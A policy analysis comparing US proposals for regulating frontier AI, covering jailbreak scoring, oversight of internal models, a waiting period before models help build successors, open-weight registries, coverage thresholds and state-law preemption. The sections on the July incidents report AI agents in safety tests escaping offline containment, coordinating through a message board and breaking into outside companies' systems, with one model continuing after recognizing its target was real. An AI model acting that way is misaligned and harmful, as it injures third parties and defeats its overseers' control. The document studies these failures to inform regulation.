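Published criteria would have helped more. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same work. Officials might have scored it higher, but they would have had to explain why.

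The companies should not set the scale alone, because a strict scale could keep their own models off the market. Commerce could publish its own version after public comment and keep the test questions classified. It would also need to state what score justifies a suspension, since without a threshold the Secretary would have as much discretion as before.

Published criteria would also make a judge's review more useful, because a judge otherwise has little to compare the Secretary's claims against. The criteria would let a company ask the court why a rival's model with the same score was still on sale, which is probably the best available test of whether officials are punishing a company for its politics.

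## What a check before release misses

Most of the plans put their main check just before a developer releases a model to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in safety tests had broken into other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for its incident, so a test before release would not have covered that model.

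### The July incidents

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models for internal use only. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of these models, comparable in scale to the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

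Starting on July 11, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on July 21. It then isolated the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

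Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realize how much the agents were communicating.

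Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not let them assess the company's safeguards or its response, so what the public knows about how OpenAI missed the warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

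Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to a total of three organizations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

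Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, but Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. The internal research model, the newest of the three models, stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

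Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator who ran a model a few hundred times before release would almost certainly miss a failure that rare, although the rate depends on both the models and how often the faulty setup put a real target within reach. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

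Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities when the harm occurred. CAISI also tests models with reduced safeguards, for good reasons. A law that requires more testing should therefore set containment standards for the testers, including government testers.

### AI research inside the laboratories

Internal use matters more when a model helps build its successor. The model may write training software, prepare data, or help design the tests that the next model must pass. A hidden fault in the first model could therefore affect the next one before anyone outside the company has examined the first.

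The best outside evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. On these estimates, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace, instead of twice.

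METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

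People still direct the research at Anthropic, where staff use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

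METR's report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement isn't a measurement, so nobody can use it to compare the two companies.

A regulator that looked only at public models would have underestimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR's comparable figure rose to 1.9 times once it included unreleased models.

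### What the plans would do about a model that stays inside

OpenAI's blueprint relies on its periodic assessments to cover internal models, because evaluations triggered by a release may not give the government enough information. The assessors would still have no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement, as Khan notes.

The interval between visits is a more immediate problem. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorized message on May 12, and the company began shutting down their test runs on July 19. An assessor who came in April and again in October would have missed all of it, unless the company's logs were good enough to reconstruct the events. OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents might not help either, because it covers incidents "involving deployed models", and a developer could argue that a research model under test is not deployed. GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the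 attack would probably have defeated that argument in July, but the next incident may involve only a research model.

Thomas would require internal models to pass safety evaluations before use. That rule would do more than OpenAI's plan would to stop a developer from giving an untested model access to its code and servers. But the July attack happened during an evaluation, before the research model could have passed or failed one. Thomas would also have the SRO audit data selection, training and monitoring, and those audits would be a better place to check whether a test environment is sealed off.

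Google's plan does the least here. The FARO would receive a signed statement before a launch, so it would not receive one for a model that the company never launched. A developer's safety framework would have to protect unreleased weights, but that guards against someone stealing a model, not against the model breaking into somebody else's computers.

The risk assessment that Amodei wants at the start of training would have applied to OpenAI's runs in May, if the law counted the research models as frontier models. At that stage, the developer could only predict a model's abilities from earlier models. But it could still answer practical questions, such as whether agents can reach the internet, who watches the logs at night and how quickly someone can stop a run. These answers seem more useful than a prediction, and an inspector could check them.

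Covering internal models would be expensive. Developers train many experimental models that they never sell. If a company trained ten for each release, covering them all would require roughly eleven times as many evaluations. CAISI, with about 30 employees, could not do that many. Congress could limit the full tests to models that exceed the developer's best public model by some margin, and apply only the containment rules to the rest.

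The reviewers would also see commercial secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, and McCandlish said that publishing it could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator, so Congress should require an unredacted report for the agency and a separate one for the public.

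### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can examine its internal workings and whether its developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that researchers have time to study the model first.

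The effect depends on how much better the new model is at research. Let a be the number of days it would take to build the next generation with the old model's help, b the number with the new model's help, and w the length of the wait. During the wait the developer keeps working with the old model and completes w/a of the job, so as long as w is less than a, the wait adds

w × (1 − b/a) days.

Suppose the job takes 150 days with the old model and 100 with the new one. A 60-day wait adds 20 days, and a 90-day wait adds 30. If the job instead takes 100 days with the old model and 10 with the new one, the same waits add 54 and 81 days. The rule would therefore delay research fairly little while AI is a moderately useful assistant, and much more if a model could suddenly do most of the research itself, which is when people would most want time to examine it.

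Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days after training ends. That would add about 5 days in the first example and 13 in the second. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will still use a model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The company may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

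Andrew Yoon of CivAI told TechCrunch that even the legally required waits Amodei proposes were "too fast", Common Dreams reports. The formula partly supports him, because the delay can never be longer than the wait. With a 90-day wait, a developer could still go through four model generations in a year. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore the more important part of the proposal, and Congress would have to say what finding justifies an extension. Without such a test, officials could hold back one company's research indefinitely, or never use the power at all.

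Even inspectors on site would find the rule difficult to enforce, because an engineer who asks the new model to fix a slow program may be maintaining the company's website or speeding up its next training run. Safety research is just as hard to separate from product development, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. If the rule applied only after training had ended, a developer could also avoid the wait by using a nearly finished version of the model.

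Congress could make the rule more workable by regulating access instead of purpose. During the wait, only named safety and security staff could use the model, on separate computers that log every request. Anthropic already requires its most sensitive models to run on restricted clusters, so this is technically possible, though those staff could still pass ideas to colleagues outside the group.

The main drawback is that a company that waits might lose its lead to one that does not. Infocom reports that Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access from China to data centers. He asked Congress to add three bills on the subject, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Export controls might give American companies more time, but they would do nothing about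 an American developer that secretly broke the rule.

Delaying a release can be useful if the company uses the time well. Anthropic says the six-week delay of its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It did not say how many were serious, which makes the number less informative.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so for those models the test before publication matters most.

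Open-weight models also need a different test. OpenAI would have CAISI assess a model together with its safeguards, which makes sense for a product that runs on the developer's servers. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so testers should assume that an attacker will. Congress could require developers based in the United States to offer a model only through their own servers for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, the developer could watch for misuse and still withdraw the model.

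That rule would not bind a foreign developer, so Thomas proposes to regulate the American businesses that run the model instead. The supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards or increased dangerous capabilities.

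Suppose a hospital trains a registered model further on medical notes. The extra training may unintentionally weaken the safeguards, and the hospital probably has nobody who can tell. It would need either a simple test from the agency or permission to make certain kinds of changes without one. Otherwise careful hospitals would give up on the model, leaving it to those willing to sign off on it without knowing whether the safeguards still work.

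The agency would also have to decide whether to test models with or without their safeguards. If it tests them without safeguards, a very good programming model might fail just because it can find flaws in software. American businesses would then lose a useful tool that criminals could still download. If it tests them with safeguards, it might clear a model that a criminal can easily make dangerous. The registry looks more useful against accidents in ordinary businesses, such as an AI agent damaging a customer's systems, than against deliberate attacks.

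If the agency later removed a model from the registry, law-abiding companies would stop using it, which could still prevent a lot of harm.

### Foreign models and the cloud

For foreign models whose developers keep the weights secret, Thomas would bar cloud hosts, resellers and other businesses from offering access unless the SRO had certified the American version. The foreign developer would have to follow the rules without having a vote or a board seat. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules.

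A cloud company that sells access to a named model can ask for the certificate, but a company that rents out computers may not know which files a customer has loaded. It would have to inspect its customers' work, which banks and hospitals would dislike, or rely on their promises.

The registry would cover Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A bank could use it through an American cloud company only if the agency had cleared the model. But a student could download a copy, or use the model through a website abroad, without involving any American business. Thomas concedes that blocking will not stop a determined user, though he argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

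He is probably right about most of the use. The claim about risk is harder to accept for weapons and cyberattacks, because a person planning either has strong reason to avoid a certified American host. Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, was among the models that could reproduce the attack demonstration obtained from Fable 5. Removing such a model from American clouds would inconvenience its legitimate users more than the most malicious ones.

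Certification would still remove the unfair advantage a foreign developer would have if it could sell to the same companies as its American competitors without passing the same tests. Thomas's charge on computing would also apply to foreign and open-weight models run on American servers, so their use would help cover the regulator's costs.

### Recognizing another country's tests

For the long term, Google proposes mutual recognition, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. A developer would face one review instead of a separate one in each country, and each government would examine the companies it can most easily inspect and punish.

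This could work well between the United States and Britain, whose AI Security Institute has already tested American models. It would be much harder with China, because the United States would have to accept a Chinese approval of Kimi K3, including a finding about cyberattacks that the Chinese government might have reason to understate. American testers could not easily share their classified tests to check the finding, and China would have the same doubts about American approvals.

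Friendly countries could also disagree about which models to approve. A country that tested only for cyberattacks and weapons, as Google proposes for the FARO, might approve a model that another country would reject because the model resists shutdown. If every member had to accept the first approval, developers would seek it from the most lenient country. If that country approved an open-weight model by mistake, nobody could recall the weights after release.

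An agreement could reduce these problems by setting a minimum list of tests and letting each country retest a model or suspend its recognition of another's approvals. OpenAI suggests that the existing network of government AI safety institutes develop shared methods and eventually help governments check whether agreed safeguards are in place. That would take years, but shared tests would be useful even to governments that don't accept one another's results.

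If governments recognized each other's deployment approvals, they would also miss models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese laboratory, like an American one, could use an unreleased model to speed up its research without asking any country for approval. To cover such models, governments would have to let each other's inspectors into laboratories in their own countries, which is a much bigger demand than accepting a certificate.

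Some dangerous models will therefore remain available whatever Congress does, and the plans include defenses that do not depend on stopping them. OpenAI wants more public investment in biodefense and cybersecurity. Anthropic recommends stockpiling protective equipment, strengthening the software that runs the internet and replacing old systems in critical infrastructure. Anthropic admits its ideas for dealing with loss of control and automated research are "less developed".

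## Who is covered, what it does to competitors, and whether state law survives

Congress must decide which developers a test, an audit or a veto would apply to. If it sets the threshold too high, the law will miss some dangerous models, but if the threshold is too low, companies that pose little danger will face costs that only the largest developers can easily afford. Congress must also decide what happens to the state laws that already bind many of the same companies.

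### Three developers and the thresholds

Anthropic combines its threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a financial threshold of more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Google would start with 10^26 FLOP alone, and Thomas starts from the same figure. The FRONTIER Act does too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

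Three fictional developers show how much the choice matters. A giant trained its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $30 billion a year from AI. A well-funded start-up trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but earns only $40 million. A low-cost developer trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $100 million and spends $200 million on research. Its model is still as good at cyberattacks as the giant's.

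| Rule | Giant | Start-up | Low-cost developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered, because of its research spending | Escapes the money test |
| 10^26 FLOP alone | Covered | Covered | Escapes the computing test |
| Great American AI Act's audits (over $500 million in revenue) | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| A test of dangerous capabilities | Covered | Covered if its model is dangerous | Covered |

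Neither Anthropic's rule nor Google's covers the low-cost developer. Google could cover it by lowering its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, but Anthropic's rule already uses that threshold and still excludes it. Anthropic's lower threshold mostly adds rich companies with smaller models. Anthropic's test of research spending is more useful, because a laboratory can build a very dangerous model years before it has much to sell.

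Developers can already train capable models with less computation than Anthropic's or Google's threshold. Engineers often estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that competed with the leading American models of its day, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of Anthropic's threshold and a thirtieth of Google's.

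A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years. Google therefore wants a capability test to replace its threshold promptly. Anthropic suggests more tentatively that a capability threshold may make sense over time. Meanwhile, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

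Under a capability test, a small developer might have to pay for an expensive evaluation to prove it is exempt. Congress could keep a computing threshold for automatic coverage and have CAISI run a short screening test, at public expense, on promising models below that threshold. CAISI would need more staff for this, but far fewer than to evaluate every model fully.

### Gomez's charge of a cartel

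On September 13, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of trying to form a cartel in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he objects to a few dominant companies both writing the rules for everyone and deciding how fast the technology advances.

Gomez's best precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating firms a special status for its capital rules, but published no criteria for other firms to earn it. Gomez says that 25 years later there were still only three, and that they then gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. His other example is a 1985 European antitrust exemption. Carmakers wanted it so they could control who sold and serviced their cars, and they argued that cars were complex and safety-critical.

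The credit-rating example is a warning about licensing AI evaluators. If SAFA, the laboratories' planned standards body, certified only a few auditors under private criteria, a new auditor might never be able to compete. Publishing the criteria would help but might not be enough. In 2006 Congress made the SEC open recognized rating-agency status to qualified applicants, yet the same three firms still issue more than 90% of ratings.

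Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers, so it benefits when customers distrust the big American laboratories. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere's merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha values the combined company at roughly $20 billion. Cohere is not a struggling start-up, though it is much smaller than its main American rivals.

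Gomez's argument is much stronger against SAFA than against a public testing agency. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez thinks solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He objected to Amodei's request that Washington loosen antitrust restrictions so companies could work together on safety.

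### Antitrust law and shared standards

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. Courts usually judge technical standards case by case, but they are much harsher on rivals who agree to limit output. A shared promise by AI developers to hold back new models might count as limiting output.

Even a real safety standard can be illegal if companies use it to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The proposal to allow it failed by four votes, and the Supreme Court upheld damages for a company that made the pipe. An AI standards body could do something similar by requiring a safeguard that works only on a developer's own servers, which would exclude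 every open-weight model. The rule might be justified, but the companies voting for it would also gain customers.

A 2004 federal law gives standards organizations some protection if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. It does not protect their member companies, but Thomas's proposed exemption for SRO members would.

An antitrust exemption may not serve the public even if the government supervises it. For decades, New York Stock Exchange members fixed the commissions they charged investors, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that they were immune from antitrust suits because the SEC had power over the rates. An exemption for AI should cover only named activities, such as tests, incident reports and delays tied to a published safety finding. It should not cover prices, customers or purchases of computing power.

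Without a new statute, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies. Those that act within it have a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the government used this power to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. An agreement on shared tests could work fairly quickly, but the White House would have a great deal of influence over who was invited.

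Board seats for smaller firms would address Gomez's complaint more directly. FINRA reserves three board seats for small brokerages, one for a mid-sized firm and three for large ones. If small AI firms are exempt from the rules, copying this would give votes to companies that gain from making their larger competitors' obligations as expensive as possible. Exempt firms should vote only on matters that affect them, such as the coverage threshold and the accreditation of auditors, and have a right to comment on the rest.

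### Do high thresholds protect small firms?

The usual reply to the cartel charge is that most small companies would not have to follow the rules. The fictional low-cost developer is exempt under both Anthropic's rule and Google's. OpenAI can't yet give this reply because it has not set a threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, disputes this reply. He attacked Anthropic's proposed legislation after Amodei published his November essay. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, Sacks said Anthropic was lobbying for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what leading models now use. He argued that a start-up that fine-tunes (trains further) an open-weight model of that size would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime".

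That would not happen to an ordinary start-up if the draft bill keeps the money test in Anthropic's June framework. But Sacks has a point about large companies that adapt someone else's model. A bank that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research might count as a frontier developer after fine-tuning an open-weight model, even though it had done almost none of the original training. Congress could solve this by counting only the computation a company adds, unless the company removes safeguards or adds a dangerous capability.

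Companies just above the threshold have the best reason to complain. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with more than $20 billion would spend less than 0.1%. A company approaching the threshold might also stop training early to stay below it. Phasing in the most expensive duties would reduce both problems, and California already does something similar.

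### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and protect employees who report serious dangers. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

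A 2025 version of SB 813, a separate California bill, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense against some injury lawsuits. This resembles Google's FARO, with a reward for joining. The legal defense conflicts with Amodei's view that following safety rules should not protect a company from liability.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and the fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

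Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. None of the three enacted laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

### What the federal plans would do to these laws

A federal law can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which sets a minimum they may exceed. OpenAI's plan to preempt state rules on frontier safety is close to a ceiling. If Congress preempted those rules before CAISI was ready to test models, the public could lose state protections and wait years for their replacement.

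The Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on developing AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), states could still enforce laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft's sponsors describe the state frontier laws as "federalized", but states could not enforce the duties that Congress displaced.

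On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they feared companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. This fear is reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. A law against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves regulates a use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply. The draft's transparency and audit rules would expire after three years, just as the states regained their powers, so Congress would have to act again to keep the federal duties.

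The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would restrict state law more narrowly. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. "New" could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, or any state duty beyond the federal ones. SB 53 might survive under the first reading but not the second, so Congress should specify which it intends.

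Lori Trahan's revised outline of November 19 would make the federal requirements a minimum instead of a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident remained 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be overridden and New York's 72-hour deadline could remain. It would be harder to decide whether a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident was more protective. Comparing laws one provision at a time would help, and the statute should specify whether a court or an agency makes the comparison.

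Anthropic's position has changed most. In June it opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, it wanted the federal law to displace only specific state functions and courts to resolve ambiguities in the states' favor. The October draft would override some state laws, including California's, in exchange for a blocking power much narrower than the June options. That does not seem to have met Anthropic's own condition. Amodei's November call for a floor is closer to the June position. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Amodei also intends his principles to guide state and foreign laws.

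The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some state laws by implication. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president cannot eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal them, but a court could strike one down if it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

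### How different are the state laws?

Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow them down. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of the bills concern subjects other than catastrophic risk, so these numbers are of little use for estimating the cost of frontier safety laws.

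The three frontier laws are quite similar. A developer covered by all of them could publish one framework that meets the strictest requirements, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor for Illinois. It would still have to check the definitions and file with several agencies. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to let a developer comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

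Utah's HB 286 suggests that more states would follow the same pattern. The bill set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable", but its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If 20 states passed such laws and each cost a developer $500,000 a year in filings and legal advice, the total of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.03% for the giant. The patchwork could therefore be a nuisance for a smaller covered company, but it would not hold back the leading laboratories.

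The industry is more persuasive when it objects to contradictory rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December 1 debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that make a website verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so. The three frontier laws have no comparable conflict in their main duties. A conflict could arise if, for example, one state required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

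State experiments can also improve the federal law. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent lawmakers will find ideas a single regulator would miss. For example, Congress could learn from the cost and results of Illinois's audits before requiring audits nationwide. Fiefia objects to a three-year freeze for a similar reason, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

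Many defenders of state power still accept federal leadership on the largest risks. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, though his own bill dealt with some of them. On November 22, the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

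The case for a single national decision is strongest for a release veto. If Texas suspended a model that California allowed, the developer would have to either withdraw the model everywhere or block users in Texas, who could get around the block with a virtual private network. The strictest state could so end up deciding for the whole country. Congress could allow only the federal government to order a frontier model stopped, and still let states demand faster reports, better audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
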